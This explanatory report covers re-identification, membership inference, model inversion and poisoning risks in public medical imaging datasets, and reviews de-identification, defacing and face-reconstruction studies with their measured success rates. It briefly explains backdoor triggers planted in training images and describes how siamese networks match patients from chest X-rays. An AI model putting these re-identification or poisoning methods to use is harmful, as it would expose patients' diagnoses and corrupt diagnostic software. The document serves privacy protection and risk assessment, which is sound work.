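# Poisoning, re-identification and model inversion risks of public medical imaging datasets

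## Public scan collections and how they can be misused

A public medical imaging dataset is a collection of X-rays, CT or MRI scans, skin photographs or other clinical images that a hospital or research body lets outsiders download. Researchers use them mainly to build software that reads images. They train a program on many thousands of images with known findings, then test it on images they held back.

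Publishers remove patients' names before releasing medical scans. Each scan still shows one person's body, often with an age, a sex and a diagnosis attached, and it goes to people the hospital doesn't know. Some of them could try to identify the patients. Others could alter the scans and redistribute them, damaging software that someone else trains on them.

Hospitals still have good reasons to publish scans. When Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) released over 100,000 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), they complained in *ChestX-ray8* that researchers had until then tested their methods for reading scans on several hundred patients at most. Shared images also let rival groups compare their algorithms, which Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*, give as a reason for publishing their Boston collection.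 They add that few people can read X-rays in some places, noting that Rwanda had 11 radiologists for 12 million people in 2015. Open data let outsiders scrutinize models too, which they could hardly do with scans that never leave one hospital. For example, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examines foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks) using chest X-rays from several sources, including the Boston collection and another public one from Stanford.

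### From the scanner to the download

MIMIC-CXR is a typical example of how scans enter a public collection. A patient has a chest X-ray at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and the machine saves it as a DICOM file, the standard format for medical scans, which stores the image with fields about the patient, the scanner and the examination. The file goes into the hospital's image archive, and a radiologist reads the image and writes a report. Years later, a research team searches the hospital's records for everyone who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, and collects all of those patients' chest X-rays and reports from that period.

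The next step is de-identification, the removal of names and other listed identifiers. Johnson and colleagues gave each patient a random eight-digit number and moved that patient's dates into the future, with the first admission between 2100 and 2200. Scans taken three weeks apart stay three weeks apart, but the original season and day of the week are lost. The team also removed identifying information from the reports and the free text in the DICOM fields, along with any identifying words the machine had printed into the image.

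The random number links all of one person's images and reports. Researchers need this link to follow a disease over time and to keep the same patient from appearing in both the training set and the test set. But anyone who recognises one image can also find that person's other images and reports. In MIMIC-CXR, the linked data can be extensive. *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025) combines the images with vital signs from hospital records, and counts 61,856 patients who appear in both the X-ray collection and a companion set of emergency department records.

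An image is of little use for training a diagnostic program until it has a label, such as "pneumonia: present". In the big chest collections, the labels mostly come from software that searches the radiologist's report without checking the image. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes one such labeller, built for a collection from Stanford Hospital. The labeller finds mentions of 14 observations, uses grammatical rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and then combines the mentions into one label per observation. *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019) relied more on people. Physicians labelled 27% of the reports by hand, and a neural network trained on those labels labelled the rest.

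These labels contain many accidental errors. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of MIMIC-CXR with ready-made labels, for which a radiologist checked 687 reports. The radiologist agreed with 97% of the labeller's mentions of pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) but with only 38% of its "No Finding" labels. The sample leaned towards patients with disease, so the second figure is probably lower than it would be across the whole collection. Even so, a few deliberately false labels would be hard to distinguish from the accidental errors.

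The finished files then go on a website, and copies spread to other sites. MIMIC-CXR is on PhysioNet, a repository of free medical data that dates from 1999, according to *From PhysioNet to foundation models*. Its publishers added the JPEG version because researchers from outside radiology find DICOM awkward. The NIH supplies ChestX-ray14, the enlarged version of its collection, as PNG files, and Google Cloud hosts those alongside a DICOM version of its own. Other copies are on data-sharing sites, including one on Hugging Face whose description is blank where it should give details of personal and sensitive information. A scan used to train a model may have been copied or converted several times since it left the hospital.

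### Some widely used collections

Four chest X-ray collections come up repeatedly in research on these attacks.

| Collection | Origin | Images | Patients | What comes with the images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, US | 112,120 | 30,805 | 14 disease labels | Johnson and colleagues |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, US | 224,316 | 65,240 | Labels for 14 observations, some marked uncertain | Irvin and colleagues |
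| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, US | 377,110 | 65,379 | De-identified reports; 14 labels in the JPEG version | Johnson and colleagues |
| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Alicante, Spain | 160,868 | about 67,000 | Report excerpts, patient demographics, labels for 174 findings and 19 diagnoses | Bustos and colleagues |

These collections differ more in their access rules than in their contents. Google Cloud lists no restrictions on the use of the NIH images, except that users must credit the source. CheXpert is free for non-commercial research under the terms attached to Stanford AIMI's *AIMI Shared Datasets*. To get MIMIC-CXR, researchers must complete a training course and sign an agreement not to share the data or try to identify anyone (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-CXR Database*). BIMCV's *PADCHEST Dataset Research Use Agreement* forbids users from sending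 even the download link to people outside their organisation and requires them to report any re-identification at once. Such terms affect what careful researchers do. For example, *Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation* is illustrated with NIH X-rays because the researchers could not print the MIMIC-CXR images they had worked with.

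Head scans can reveal what a patient looks like, because software can rebuild the surface of a face from a detailed CT or MRI scan (Wahid, Glerean and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence for Radiation Oncology Applications Using Public Datasets*, 2022). The Cancer Imaging Archive, a US repository of cancer scans, has a special licence for collections in which the faces remain. The *TCIA Data Transfer License for Undefaced Imaging Collections* (2021) forbids users from trying to identify or contact the people in the images without specific written approval. Researchers studying skin disease use collections such as Fitzpatrick 17k, one of the datasets that Knolle, Menten and colleagues used in a privacy audit, *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (2026). A skin photograph may have no DICOM fields to clean, but it can show a tattoo or birthmark that could identify the patient.

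Developers often pool several collections. *CXR-LLaVA*, a language model that interprets chest X-rays, used 592,580 frontal images from seven collections, including all four in the table.

### De-identified and anonymous data

Anonymisation is a stronger claim than de-identification. Data are anonymous when nobody can identify a person in them by any reasonably likely means (the law has its own tests for this).

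A release that Google cancelled in 2017 shows how an image can be de-identified in the everyday sense without being anonymous. The NIH had given Google more than 100,000 chest X-rays, and staff at both organisations had worked to remove personal data from them. Two days before publication, the NIH warned that some of the images still showed the date of the scan or the patient's jewellery, according to Advisory Board (2019). *Google Almost Made 100,000 Chest X-Rays Public* (Price, 2019), citing the Washington Post, reports that Google then dropped the project. A more careful check would have caught the dates, but jewellery is a harder problem. A program that deletes DICOM fields and printed text would leave an unusual pendant visible, and a sister who knows the pendant would recognise the patient even without a name or date.

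People in the field use "de-identified" and "anonymised" loosely. When the NIH Clinical Center (2017) announced its release of over 100,000 chest X-rays that September, it called them "anonymized". Wahid and colleagues observe that definitions of the terms can contradict each other, and use them interchangeably. Treating the terms as equivalent can mislead. Yesil (2026), in *New Checklist Finds Public Imaging Datasets Often Unusable*, reports that nine of ten public datasets met a checklist's item on de-identification, and concludes that the patients' data are safe. That doesn't follow, because even without the identifiers, the images or the attached data may still single out a patient, in which case the data are only weakly anonymised.

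### How a classifier produces a confidence score

Several attacks exploit a single number that diagnostic models output, the probability of a finding. A diagnostic classifier takes in an image and computes a probability for each finding using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, software runs a small batch of images through the model, compares the probabilities with the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Irvin and colleagues used batches of 16 images and went through the CheXpert training set three times.

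For a finding with label y (1 if present, 0 if absent) and predicted probability p, the usual measure of error is

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If pneumonia is present and the model gives it a probability of 0.78, the loss is about 0.25. At a probability of 0.10, the loss is about 2.3, and the correction to the weights is larger. The simplest version of the CheXpert method adds up the losses for the 14 observations, leaving out any whose label is uncertain.

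The model's confidence score is the probability it outputs, which a doctor might see as "a 78% chance of pneumonia" (an example from Knolle and colleagues). Training pushes the score towards the label directly for images in the training set, and only indirectly for other images. As a result, a model is often slightly more confident on its training images, and this difference gives some information about whose images were in the training set.

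Researchers commonly judge a classifier by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model whose probabilities are all too high can still have an excellent AUC. The CheXpert models reached AUCs between 0.81 and 0.94 on five findings. Researchers also use AUC to measure attacks, where a positive case may be a scan that was in the training set or a pair of scans from the same person.

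### Four attacks

Re-identification means linking a de-identified image to a named person or to other records of the same person. It requires only the images and any accompanying data, not a diagnostic model.

Membership inference means working out from a model's outputs whether it was trained on a given person's data. Learning that it was reveals a diagnosis if everyone in the training set had cancer, but may be harmless if the model was trained on the general population.

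In model inversion, an attacker tries to recover features or images from a trained model's training data. Membership inference, by contrast, starts with a record the attacker already has.

Data poisoning means altering training images or labels so that the model trained on them behaves wrongly. If the wrong behaviour appears only when an input contains a certain mark, it is called a backdoor, and the mark is its trigger.

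### What a public collection contributes to an attack

The simplest attack uses the collection itself. An attacker who has a copy and some outside knowledge that leads to a name, such as the pendant or the day a neighbour went to hospital, can learn the diagnosis and everything else filed under the same patient number. An attacker can also get information from a model trained on the collection. This requires access to the model and, for membership inference, the scan of the person in question. Attacks on models may add little when the training images are public, because anyone who holds a scan can download ChestX-ray14 and look for it there. They matter more when the training images are available only under an agreement, or never left the hospital, while the model itself circulates freely.

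An attacker can also match an image from elsewhere against a public collection. *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature* (Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who has an X-ray of a known person and a model that judges whether two X-rays show the same patient. The attacker compares the known X-ray with every image in the collection and gets either a yes or no for each, or a list ranked by similarity. A correct match reveals that person's other scans and diagnoses, as well as their treatment history and the name of the hospital where the collection includes them. Random patient numbers are a weak defence because the attacker already knows the person's name.

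Public images can help an attacker target patients who are not in them. Suppose a private hospital's model gives one patient a 97% chance of pneumonia. The score might be high because that scan was in the training set, or just because the pneumonia is obvious. To tell these apart, an attacker can use similar scans, or a second model trained on similar scans, to estimate what score would be normal. Knolle and colleagues used a ready-made PadChest model this way when they tested models trained on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The attacker must already have the target's scan and be able to query the target model, and gains a better guess about whether the scan was in the training set. Perfectly anonymising the PadChest images would make no difference, because the comparison does not depend on whose scans they are.

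In a poisoning attack, the attacker puts tampered images or labels into a collection to influence a diagnostic model that other people build and trust. The attacker needs neither a scan of a known person nor access to the finished model, though to set off a backdoor somebody must later get the trigger into an image that the model reads. The attacker must get the tampered data into somebody's training set, either by contributing files while a publisher is assembling a collection or by offering an altered copy for download. The PadChest agreement prohibits both modifying the data and passing them on, but this does little to stop a person who means harm. Pooling collections increases the exposure. *CXR-LLaVA* used seven, so it depended on the integrity of each one and of every copy its developers downloaded.

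## Removing names, text and faces before release

A hospital that wants to publish scans has to look for identifying details in the DICOM fields, the image itself, the written report and, for head scans, the shape of the face. Removing these details prevents the easiest ways of finding a patient's name, but it doesn't make the data anonymous, because the anatomy inside the body may still identify the patient. Tests of the available tools show that they often miss some of these details.

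### Cleaning the DICOM fields

Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, hospitals can use the "safe harbor" method, which requires them to remove 18 types of identifier. *A DICOM Image De-identification Algorithm in the MIDI-B Challenge* (Jiang, Xie and Wan, 2025) lists these types, which include names, record numbers, device serial numbers, ages over 89 and any date more precise than a year. The DICOM standard has its own rules about which fields need protection.

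Some fields, such as the patient's name, are easy to clean because a program can find them by their numeric tags and overwrite them. Free text is harder because a technician may have typed a name or phone number into the description of an examination. Private fields are also hard to clean because each scanner manufacturer defines its own. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* (Clunie, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports that curators at The Cancer Imaging Archive have found patients' details in the fields for the scanner station and the requested contrast agent, and stray text in fields meant for numbers. If a publisher deleted every doubtful field, researchers would lose information about how the scans were made.

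De-identification tools were hard to compare until recently, because a public test would have exposed real patients' details. The US National Cancer Institute's Medical Image De-Identification Initiative (MIDI) avoided this problem by inserting invented details into scans that were already de-identified. Its researchers put these details in both likely and unlikely places, and wrote an answer key listing what a tool should change and what it should keep. In a 2024 challenge, ten teams ran their tools on 29,660 of these images from 322 patients. *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (Pei, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reports overall scores between 97.91% and 99.93%.

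Those scores overstate how well the tools remove identifying text. About 85% of the 581,265 required actions are to leave something intact, such as a harmless word or an image without printed text, and a program that did nothing would pass almost all of those. Only 5,816 actions involve removing identifying text from the fields, and each team failed between 103 and 1,338 of them, or 1.8% to 23%.

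Pei and colleagues also calculated a fairer score that gives each type of action equal weight:

score = (1/N) Σ (Cᵢ / Sᵢ)

Here N is the number of action types (ten), Sᵢ is the number of actions of type i, and Cᵢ is how many of those the tool got right. The winning team does much worse on this measure because it missed most of the text printed into the images.

| Team | Official score | Equal-weight score | Failed text removals from fields (of 5,816) | Failed text removals from images (of 15) |
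|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 2 (winner) | 99.93% | 92.39% | 142 | 11 |
| Team 6 (Jiang and colleagues) | 99.92% | 99.42% | 326 | 0 |
| Team 5 | 99.91% | 99.79% | 103 | 0 |
| Team 7 (last) | 97.91% | 91.95% | 245 | 8 |

In one failure, a tool deleted the word "mass" from a study description but kept an identity number. Most teams searched free text with regular expressions, which are patterns such as "three digits, a dash, two digits". Jiang and colleagues wrote 53 of them, and also treated words near "at" or "by" as possible names of clinics or people. Several teams had developed their patterns over years at their own institutions and still had to adjust them for the challenge. A hospital that adopts one of these tools should expect to adjust it too, especially if its records aren't in English, the only language in the test.

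The institute also tried a commercial service from Google, with extra scripts. Clunie and colleagues report that it performed more than 98% of actions correctly but, on the harder of two test sets, removed only 85% of the identifying text. It missed names joined by underscores and some non-Western names, and it sometimes misread "MR" (magnetic resonance) as the title "Mr." Processing about 5 GB of scans cost roughly $70, excluding storage and staff time.

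### Replacing identifiers and shifting dates

Publishers replace patient numbers and dates instead of deleting them, as the MIMIC-CXR team did, so that each patient's scans stay linked and in order. Jiang and colleagues used a table to replace each patient's number with a new one. DICOM also gives every examination and image its own identifier. The team passed these identifiers through a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same scrambled output, so related files stayed linked. They also chose a different number of days for each patient, between 1 and 365, and subtracted it from all of that patient's dates.

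Replacing identifiers consistently is routine programming, and most teams in the challenge did it almost perfectly. Mistakes break the links between files. One team left 7,019 of 40,633 identifiers inconsistent with its own table of replacements.

A more dangerous mistake is to shift the dates in the date fields but miss one elsewhere. Suppose a scan's date field now reads 10 November 2015, but the free text still gives the true date, 3 March 2016. Anyone who reads both can work out that this patient's dates were moved back 114 days and restore all the others. If each patient has a different shift, the mistake exposes only that patient's dates. Some dates are also hard to recognise. Clunie and colleagues mention a microscope slide file in which an undocumented block of text contained a Unix timestamp, a count of seconds that looks like any other large number.

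The challenge's scoring program checked that each date had changed, but not that all of a patient's dates had moved by the same amount. A publisher can check this by comparing the intervals between each patient's scans before and after the shift.

### Finding text in the pixels

Cleaning the DICOM fields does not remove text that is part of the image itself. Ultrasound machines often print the patient's name and date of birth into the picture. CT scanners save pages of radiation dose figures as images, and some chest X-rays have a faint date and time in one corner.

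A typical tool locates areas that look like text, reads them with character recognition, decides which words are identifying and paints over them. This process is slow. Jiang and colleagues needed nearly 42 hours to process the challenge images, and finding and removing text took 99% of that time.

The tools missed some identifying text and removed some content they should have kept. Some left half a name or a date of birth visible. Others painted over anatomy, or deleted "semi-upright", which describes how the patient was positioned. Team 7 altered 864 images that it should have left alone. Four teams removed all of the identifying text, but there were only 15 cases, too few to give much confidence in the result. A tool that misses 18% of printed identifiers would still get all 15 right about one time in twenty.

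Publishers also overlook whole pages of text stored as images. These pages can show the patient's details even when their DICOM fields are clean. *A Multi-Dimensional Framework for Data Quality Assurance in Cancer Imaging Repositories* describes a program that searches for them. The simplest remedy is to leave out suspicious types of image. *Secondary use of radiological imaging data* reports that a standard tool at Vanderbilt's medical center left about 2% of identifiers behind. A second filter that removed screenshots, scanned reports and other unusual images reduced this to about 1%.

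### Cleaning the reports

Names can appear anywhere in a radiologist's report. Software can replace each name it finds with a placeholder such as "[PERSON]" or with a surrogate, which is a realistic invented name. Surrogates help hide any real names the software misses, because a reader can't easily tell the real names from the invented ones.

In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) tested 15 programs that detect names and other identifiers, using 400 German cardiology letters as well as court judgments, e-mails, and a mixture of news and other texts. For releases where privacy comes first, they recommend replacing everything flagged by at least one of 13 programs. In the letters, this left one of 2,800 mentions of people in place and altered about 13% of the words that weren't identifiers.

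The results were worse for identifiers other than personal names. At least one identifier remained in 9.5% of the letters, affecting 13.3% of the patients. These figures are more useful to a hospital than the share of words caught, because a single missed detail can be enough to identify someone.

The researchers then attacked the cleaned text. They tried matching the most frequent surrogates to the most common names on a public list, which identified nobody. They also tried to recognise people from the words around their names. On the e-mails, this attack ranked the right person first 72% of the time before cleaning. After cleaning, the rate fell to 0.9%, or 3.9% when the attack was trained, compared with 0.03% for guessing. When the team replaced only what two programs had both flagged, the names left in the e-mails rose from 152 to 1,816 and the untrained attack succeeded about five times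 as often. Maier (2026) concludes in a blog post, also called *The Text Beside the Image*, that hospitals should spend their effort on finding more identifiers rather than on cleverer replacements.

In another test, a language model was given a passage from a court judgment and ten possible names. It picked the right name 34% of the time when the text had placeholders and 11% of the time when it had surrogates, close to the 10% expected from guessing. This is probably because the judgments were in the model's training data and the invented names made the match harder. An attacker who knows the scheme can remove this advantage by turning the surrogates back into placeholders. On the cardiology letters, which aren't freely available, the model did no better than chance with either method.

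Maier's post describes the cleaning of clinical text as now very safe, given enough detectors, but the letters are weak evidence for that. They had already been de-identified, and the researchers inserted new names themselves, so the test may not have included the misspellings and nicknames found in real correspondence. Recognising patients from context hardly worked even before cleaning (2.7%), partly because most patients appear in only one letter. The team also deliberately left dates unchanged, so a hospital using this method would have to shift them separately.

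Real reports also mention relatives. *ClinFly* describes a program that removed 443 of the 449 identifiers in 50 reports, most of which were about children. Each of the three serious misses was a mother's maiden name.

Careful cleaning does little harm to the medical content. When Maier and colleagues replaced everything that any of their 15 programs flagged, a model's score for extracting medications fell from 0.371 to 0.346. Bao (2026) found in *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* that replacing or blacking out identifiers changed the accuracy of automatic diagnosis coding by at most one percentage point.

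### Turning a head scan into a face

A CT or MRI scan of the head is a three-dimensional grid of small cubes called voxels, each with a number for its brightness. Skin and air have very different values, so software can find the boundary between them. Uchida, Kin and colleagues (2023), in *De-Identification Technique with Facial Deformation in Head CT Images*, set a threshold of −200 on a scale where air is about −1,000 and water is 0. Their software built a grey surface along that boundary, lit it from one direction and took a snapshot from the front that looks like a plaster bust.

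Face recognition software converts the snapshot into an embedding, a list of numbers, and does the same with a photograph. It then measures how far apart the two lists are. A common measure is the cosine distance,

d = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u and v are the two embeddings. A small d suggests the same person.

Christopher Schwarz and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic tested whether they could identify research volunteers from their MRI scans. They photographed 84 people and rendered a face from each person's scan under various kinds of lighting. Then they used Microsoft's commercial face recognition service to match the photographs to the scans. Clunie and colleagues report that the right scan ranked first for 83% of the volunteers, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

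Later tests of the same kind reached match rates of 97–98% for MRI, 78% for CT and 32–41% for PET, a type of scan that shows activity in tissue and has less facial detail. Rates for MRI and CT were much lower in earlier studies using older methods, where people matched MRI faces 40% of the time and software matched CT faces 27.5% of the time. In the later tests, some fast, coarse MRI scans carried little risk, with match rates of 8% or less.

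Microsoft has since restricted access to its service, so Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues repeated the exercise with free software in *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re-identification of Imaging Research Participants* (2025). They used iPad photographs of 182 people and made 81 pictures from each MRI scan, varying the camera and lighting. The best programs identified the right person 58–59% of the time. Anyone with a laptop and some programming skill could probably do the same.

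### Why a small study group is easier to search

These match rates apply to a search through 84 or 182 scans. Suppose each wrong scan has a probability q of looking more like the photograph than the right scan does. If these chances are independent, the right scan comes first among N scans with probability

P = (1 − q)^(N − 1)

With q = 0.002, P is about 85% for 84 scans, 14% for 1,000 and practically zero for 10,000. Real faces don't fit this calculation exactly, and someone with a very distinctive face would remain easy to find in a large group. Still, each extra candidate adds another chance that a lookalike will match better than the right person.

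Identifying a patient is therefore easier for an attacker who has a neighbour's photograph and knows that she joined a particular Alzheimer's study, because only that study's scans need to be searched. An attacker who starts with an unknown scan has to search photographs of everybody who might be the patient. The Mayo experiments tested the first situation, and guaranteed that the right scan was in the group. A real attacker would get a best match even for a neighbour who had never been scanned, and might have no way of knowing that it was wrong.

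Larger face searches produce more false matches. *Development of a defacing algorithm* (O'Sullivan-Steben, Galarneau and Kildea, 2025) compared faces from the CT scans of cancer patients. The software correctly matched two scans of the same person for 68 of 70 patients, but it also wrongly matched 11% of pairs from different people. At that rate, a search through 10,000 strangers would produce over 1,000 false matches. A stricter threshold would reduce false matches but miss more true ones.

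Nobody seems to have a good estimate for a search of a whole population. When participants at the National Cancer Institute's workshop asked for one, the answer was that it would need a new dataset and special consent from the people in it. For now, the Mayo results justify caution about sharing head scans with faces, mainly because an attacker often will know which study somebody joined. (Whether the law treats such a scan as a facial photograph is a separate question.)

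### Comparing ways to remove a face

The oldest tools delete the face. QuickShear cuts away everything in front of a flat plane, while PyDeface lines up a standard face mask with the scan and deletes what lies under it. Other tools blur or distort the surface. The Mayo group's mri_reface replaces the face with an average one and matches the new face's brightness and noise to the rest of the scan.

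In *Balancing privacy and performance*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran the defacing tools QuickShear, PyDeface and mri_reface on 600 head scans and inspected every result. Uchida and colleagues marked 400 points on each face by hand and moved them towards another patient's face. O'Sullivan-Steben and colleagues built a tool for head and neck cancer, where the tumour may be near the face. It removes the area around the eyes and forehead but spares any tissue that the radiotherapy was meant to treat.

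| Method | Evidence that it hides the face | Problems | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuickShear | Visible facial features remained in 14–19% of scans | Damaged other anatomy in 5–8% | Wang and colleagues |
| PyDeface | Visible facial features remained in 5–10% of scans | Damaged other anatomy in 3–4% | Wang and colleagues |
| mri_reface | Match rate fell from 97–98% to 8% for MRI, and from 78% to 5% for CT | Can replace a tumour in or near the face | Clunie and colleagues |
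| Distortion towards another face | Software's confidence in a match stayed below 90 out of 100 for all 119 scans | Somebody must place the points by hand | Uchida and colleagues |
| Removal of the eye region | Match rate between two scans of a patient fell from 97% to 4% | Failed on 4% of scans, where nobody had outlined the eyes | O'Sullivan-Steben and colleagues |

The evidence in the table varies in strength. A human reviewer can see that a nose is still there, but can't tell whether software would recognise what remains. A confidence score below 90 is a lenient test, because the right person might still come first in a ranked list. The figures for mri_reface are the most relevant to an attack with photographs, though they come from the group that developed it.

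Publishers who remove the face from a scan can forget that it may also exist in other files. Radiotherapy records include an outline of the body and a map of the radiation dose, and O'Sullivan-Steben and colleagues point out that software can rebuild the face from either. Their tool trims both to match the altered scan.

### Restoring a removed face

Deleting a face from a scan may not prevent re-identification, because generative AI can fill in what is missing. In 2019, researchers restored faces that a tool had blurred. More recently, a team trained diffusion models, the kind of AI behind many image generators, to rebuild faces that defacing tools had removed from MRI scans. Vanderbilt University's *Pitfalls of defacing whole head MRI* (2025) reports that the rebuilt faces were closer to the originals than an average face was, and that the method also worked on scans from datasets it hadn't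 trained on.

This is a good reason not to treat a deleted face as permanently gone, but it doesn't quite show that an attacker could name the patient. The researchers measured distances between surfaces, and a face can be closer than average to the original without being close enough to recognise.

Replacing the face seems to protect identity better than deleting it. In a follow-up, *Red Teaming mri_reface*, the same kind of attack was less successful against mri_reface than against the tools tested earlier. One suggested reason is that a deleted face leaves an obvious hole for the AI to fill, whereas a replaced one blends into the rest of the head, so the attacker doesn't know exactly what to rebuild.

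### What defacing costs

Removing a face can change measurements of the brain even when the brain's voxels stay the same. Analysis software usually starts by aligning the head with a standard template, relying partly on the face, especially the nose. Some programs also classify tissue by comparing brightness across the whole image. Clunie and colleagues report that the effect of mri_reface on brain volumes was smaller than the difference between two scans of the same person.

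AI models can be more sensitive. Wang and colleagues first tested segmentation, in which software outlines a structure, here the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. They scored it with the Dice coefficient,

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

where A is the software's outline and B is an expert's. Perfect overlap gives 1. One program scored 0.98 on the original scans, 0.95 after mri_reface, 0.91 after PyDeface and 0.90 after QuickShear.

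They also had a model write reports on emergency head CTs, and three physicians rated the reports on a six-point scale without knowing which scans they came from. The average rating fell from 4.75 for the original scans to 2.35 for scans processed with mri_reface, and was slightly lower for the other two tools. A standard automatic measure, which counts short phrases shared with the real report, barely changed (from 0.12 to 0.11 for mri_reface). The researchers recommend mri_reface as a practical compromise, which seems reasonable for segmentation but is hard to reconcile with such a large drop in the physicians' ratings.

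That comparison may be flawed. The researchers report training the model on 33,128 scans, which is the entire collection from which they drew their 200 test scans. If the model was trained on the original versions of the test scans, its reports on those versions would look better than they should, and the comparison would exaggerate the harm from defacing.

*Segmentation stability of human head and neck cancer* reports how training on defaced scans affected models that outline organs near a tumour. On original scans, a model trained on originals had a Dice score of 0.760, while models trained on defaced scans scored 0.742 and 0.736 with two of the tools but only 0.449 with PyDeface. The choice of tool evidently mattered far more than defacing itself. A model trained on original scans also did worse on defaced ones, so a public collection that mixes original and defaced scans could mislead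 anyone who tests a model on it.

Standard defacing tools were mostly designed for brain research and can remove salivary glands and lymph nodes that matter in head and neck cancer. The eye-region method avoids most of this loss. O'Sullivan-Steben and colleagues used commercial software to outline organs before and after defacing. The outlines were identical for organs below the removed area, and average Dice scores were above 0.95 for organs level with it.

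Defacing can also remove useful information. The face-restoration study used the facial part of MRI scans to predict muscle density elsewhere in the body, and the predictions were significantly worse after defacing. Publishers can't anticipate every such use, but they can test the likeliest ones on a few hundred scans before defacing the rest, and tell users which defacing tool and version they chose.

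### Black bars on clinical photographs

Doctors have covered patients' eyes with black bars since the mid-twentieth century. Cho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How much of a face is a face*, tested this on artificial portraits so that no real person was at risk. They covered different parts of each face, had a diffusion model fill in the gaps, and used free software to judge whether the result showed the same person as the original. Across 8,702 faces, the software matched 98.9% to the originals when only the eyes had been covered, and 33.9% when the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth had all been covered.

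These numbers probably overstate the danger from a real attacker. The software compared each restored picture with the photograph it came from, so everything outside the covered area was the same. An attacker would normally have a different photograph, with different lighting and expression, and would have to search among many people. Even so, a bar over the eyes leaves most of the face visible, and a publisher shouldn't count it as de-identification. Cropping the photograph to the affected skin is safer where the diagnosis allows it, provided no tattoo or birthmark remains.

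### Checking a sample

Specialists at the National Cancer Institute's workshop thought that fully automatic cleaning was close, but that people still needed to check the results. The size of the check matters. If a fraction p of the files still contains an identifier, the chance that a random sample of n files includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of files are affected, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. A clean sample of 300 is therefore decent evidence that fewer than 1% of files are affected, but in a collection of 200,000, that could still mean nearly 2,000 files.

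Errors also tend to cluster. One ultrasound machine may print names in a corner that the software doesn't scan, and a random sample might not include any of its images. It makes sense to check some files from every hospital, scanner model and image type, and to check more wherever identifying details turn up.

Software can help reviewers decide where to look. In a US project on tumour tissue, the coordinators extracted all the text hidden in the files and had a language program rank it by how likely it was to contain names or other identifiers. Reviewers then sent suspicious values back to the hospitals. An identifier the software misses may never reach a reviewer, so people should also read some files that it doesn't flag.

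Reviewers should also look at the images under different display settings. Clunie and colleagues describe a published microscope slide image that showed the edge of its label, including the patient's name. Raising the contrast revealed more text under the ink that was supposed to hide it. For head scans, a reviewer can render the face to see within seconds whether the face-removal tool worked, then run face recognition software on a sample to catch subtler failures.

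This check has to come early. Google cancelled its release of the NIH chest X-rays after the NIH warned of the problem only two days before the planned date. With more time, the two organisations might have removed the affected images and published the rest.

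## Testing whether the anatomy itself identifies the patient

A chest X-ray with clean DICOM fields and no printed text still shows the patient's ribs, lungs and heart. Their shapes vary between people and change slowly, so a neural network can learn to recognise a patient from them. Hospitals can measure how well this works on their own images before releasing them. However, a program that compares two images very accurately can still produce mostly false matches when it searches a large collection, and even a correct match doesn't supply a name.

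### How a network learns to match patients

Packhäuser and colleagues trained a siamese network on pairs of chest X-rays whose patient numbers they knew. The network passes both images through the same layers, turns each into an embedding of 128 numbers, then compares the embeddings and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Training pushes the score towards 1 for two images of the same patient and towards 0 for images of different patients, using the same loss formula as a diagnostic classifier. The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a match.

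Other groups train on triplets: an image of a patient (a), another image of the same patient (p) and an image of somebody else (n). A standard loss is

loss = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

where d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a margin that the researchers choose. Suppose the patient's two images are 0.4 apart, the stranger's image is 0.5 from the first one, and the margin is 0.2. The loss is then 0.1, and training adjusts the weights to pull the patient's images together and push the stranger's away. It stops adjusting for this triplet once the stranger's image is at least 0.2 farther away than the patient's own. Macpherson, Hutchinson and colleagues (2023), in *Patient Reidentification from Chest Radiographs*, trained a network this way on X-rays from six UK hospitals. They used the distance between two embeddings to estimate the probability that both images came from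 the same patient.

A trained network can match images of patients who were not in its training data, because it has learned which features tell people apart in general. Its user still has to choose a threshold for calling two images a match. A looser threshold raises both the sensitivity, which is the share of same-patient pairs the network labels as matches, and the false match rate, which is the share of different-patient pairs it labels as matches.

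### How well chest X-rays match

Packhäuser and colleagues trained a network on ChestX-ray14 to tell whether two X-rays came from the same patient. They used different patients for training and testing, and tested the network on 100,000 pairs, half of them from the same patient. It reached an AUC of 0.994 and classified 95.6% of the pairs correctly. With 100,000 training pairs instead of 800,000, the AUC was only 0.861.

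A version of the network recognised 97% of same-patient pairs taken less than a year apart and still recognised 86% of those taken twelve years apart. New diseases in the later image made almost no difference. Maps of the image areas that most influenced the network highlighted the ribs, collarbones, lungs and heart.

The researchers also trained a second network to rank images by similarity. Given one X-ray from a test set of 25,596, it ranked another image of the same patient first 99.6% of the time. When they shrank the images from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side, the figure was still 97.6%, so publishing small copies would offer little protection. Without further training, the network ranked the right patient first for 94.4% of images from CheXpert and 88.2% of those from a small, mixed collection of COVID-19 images.

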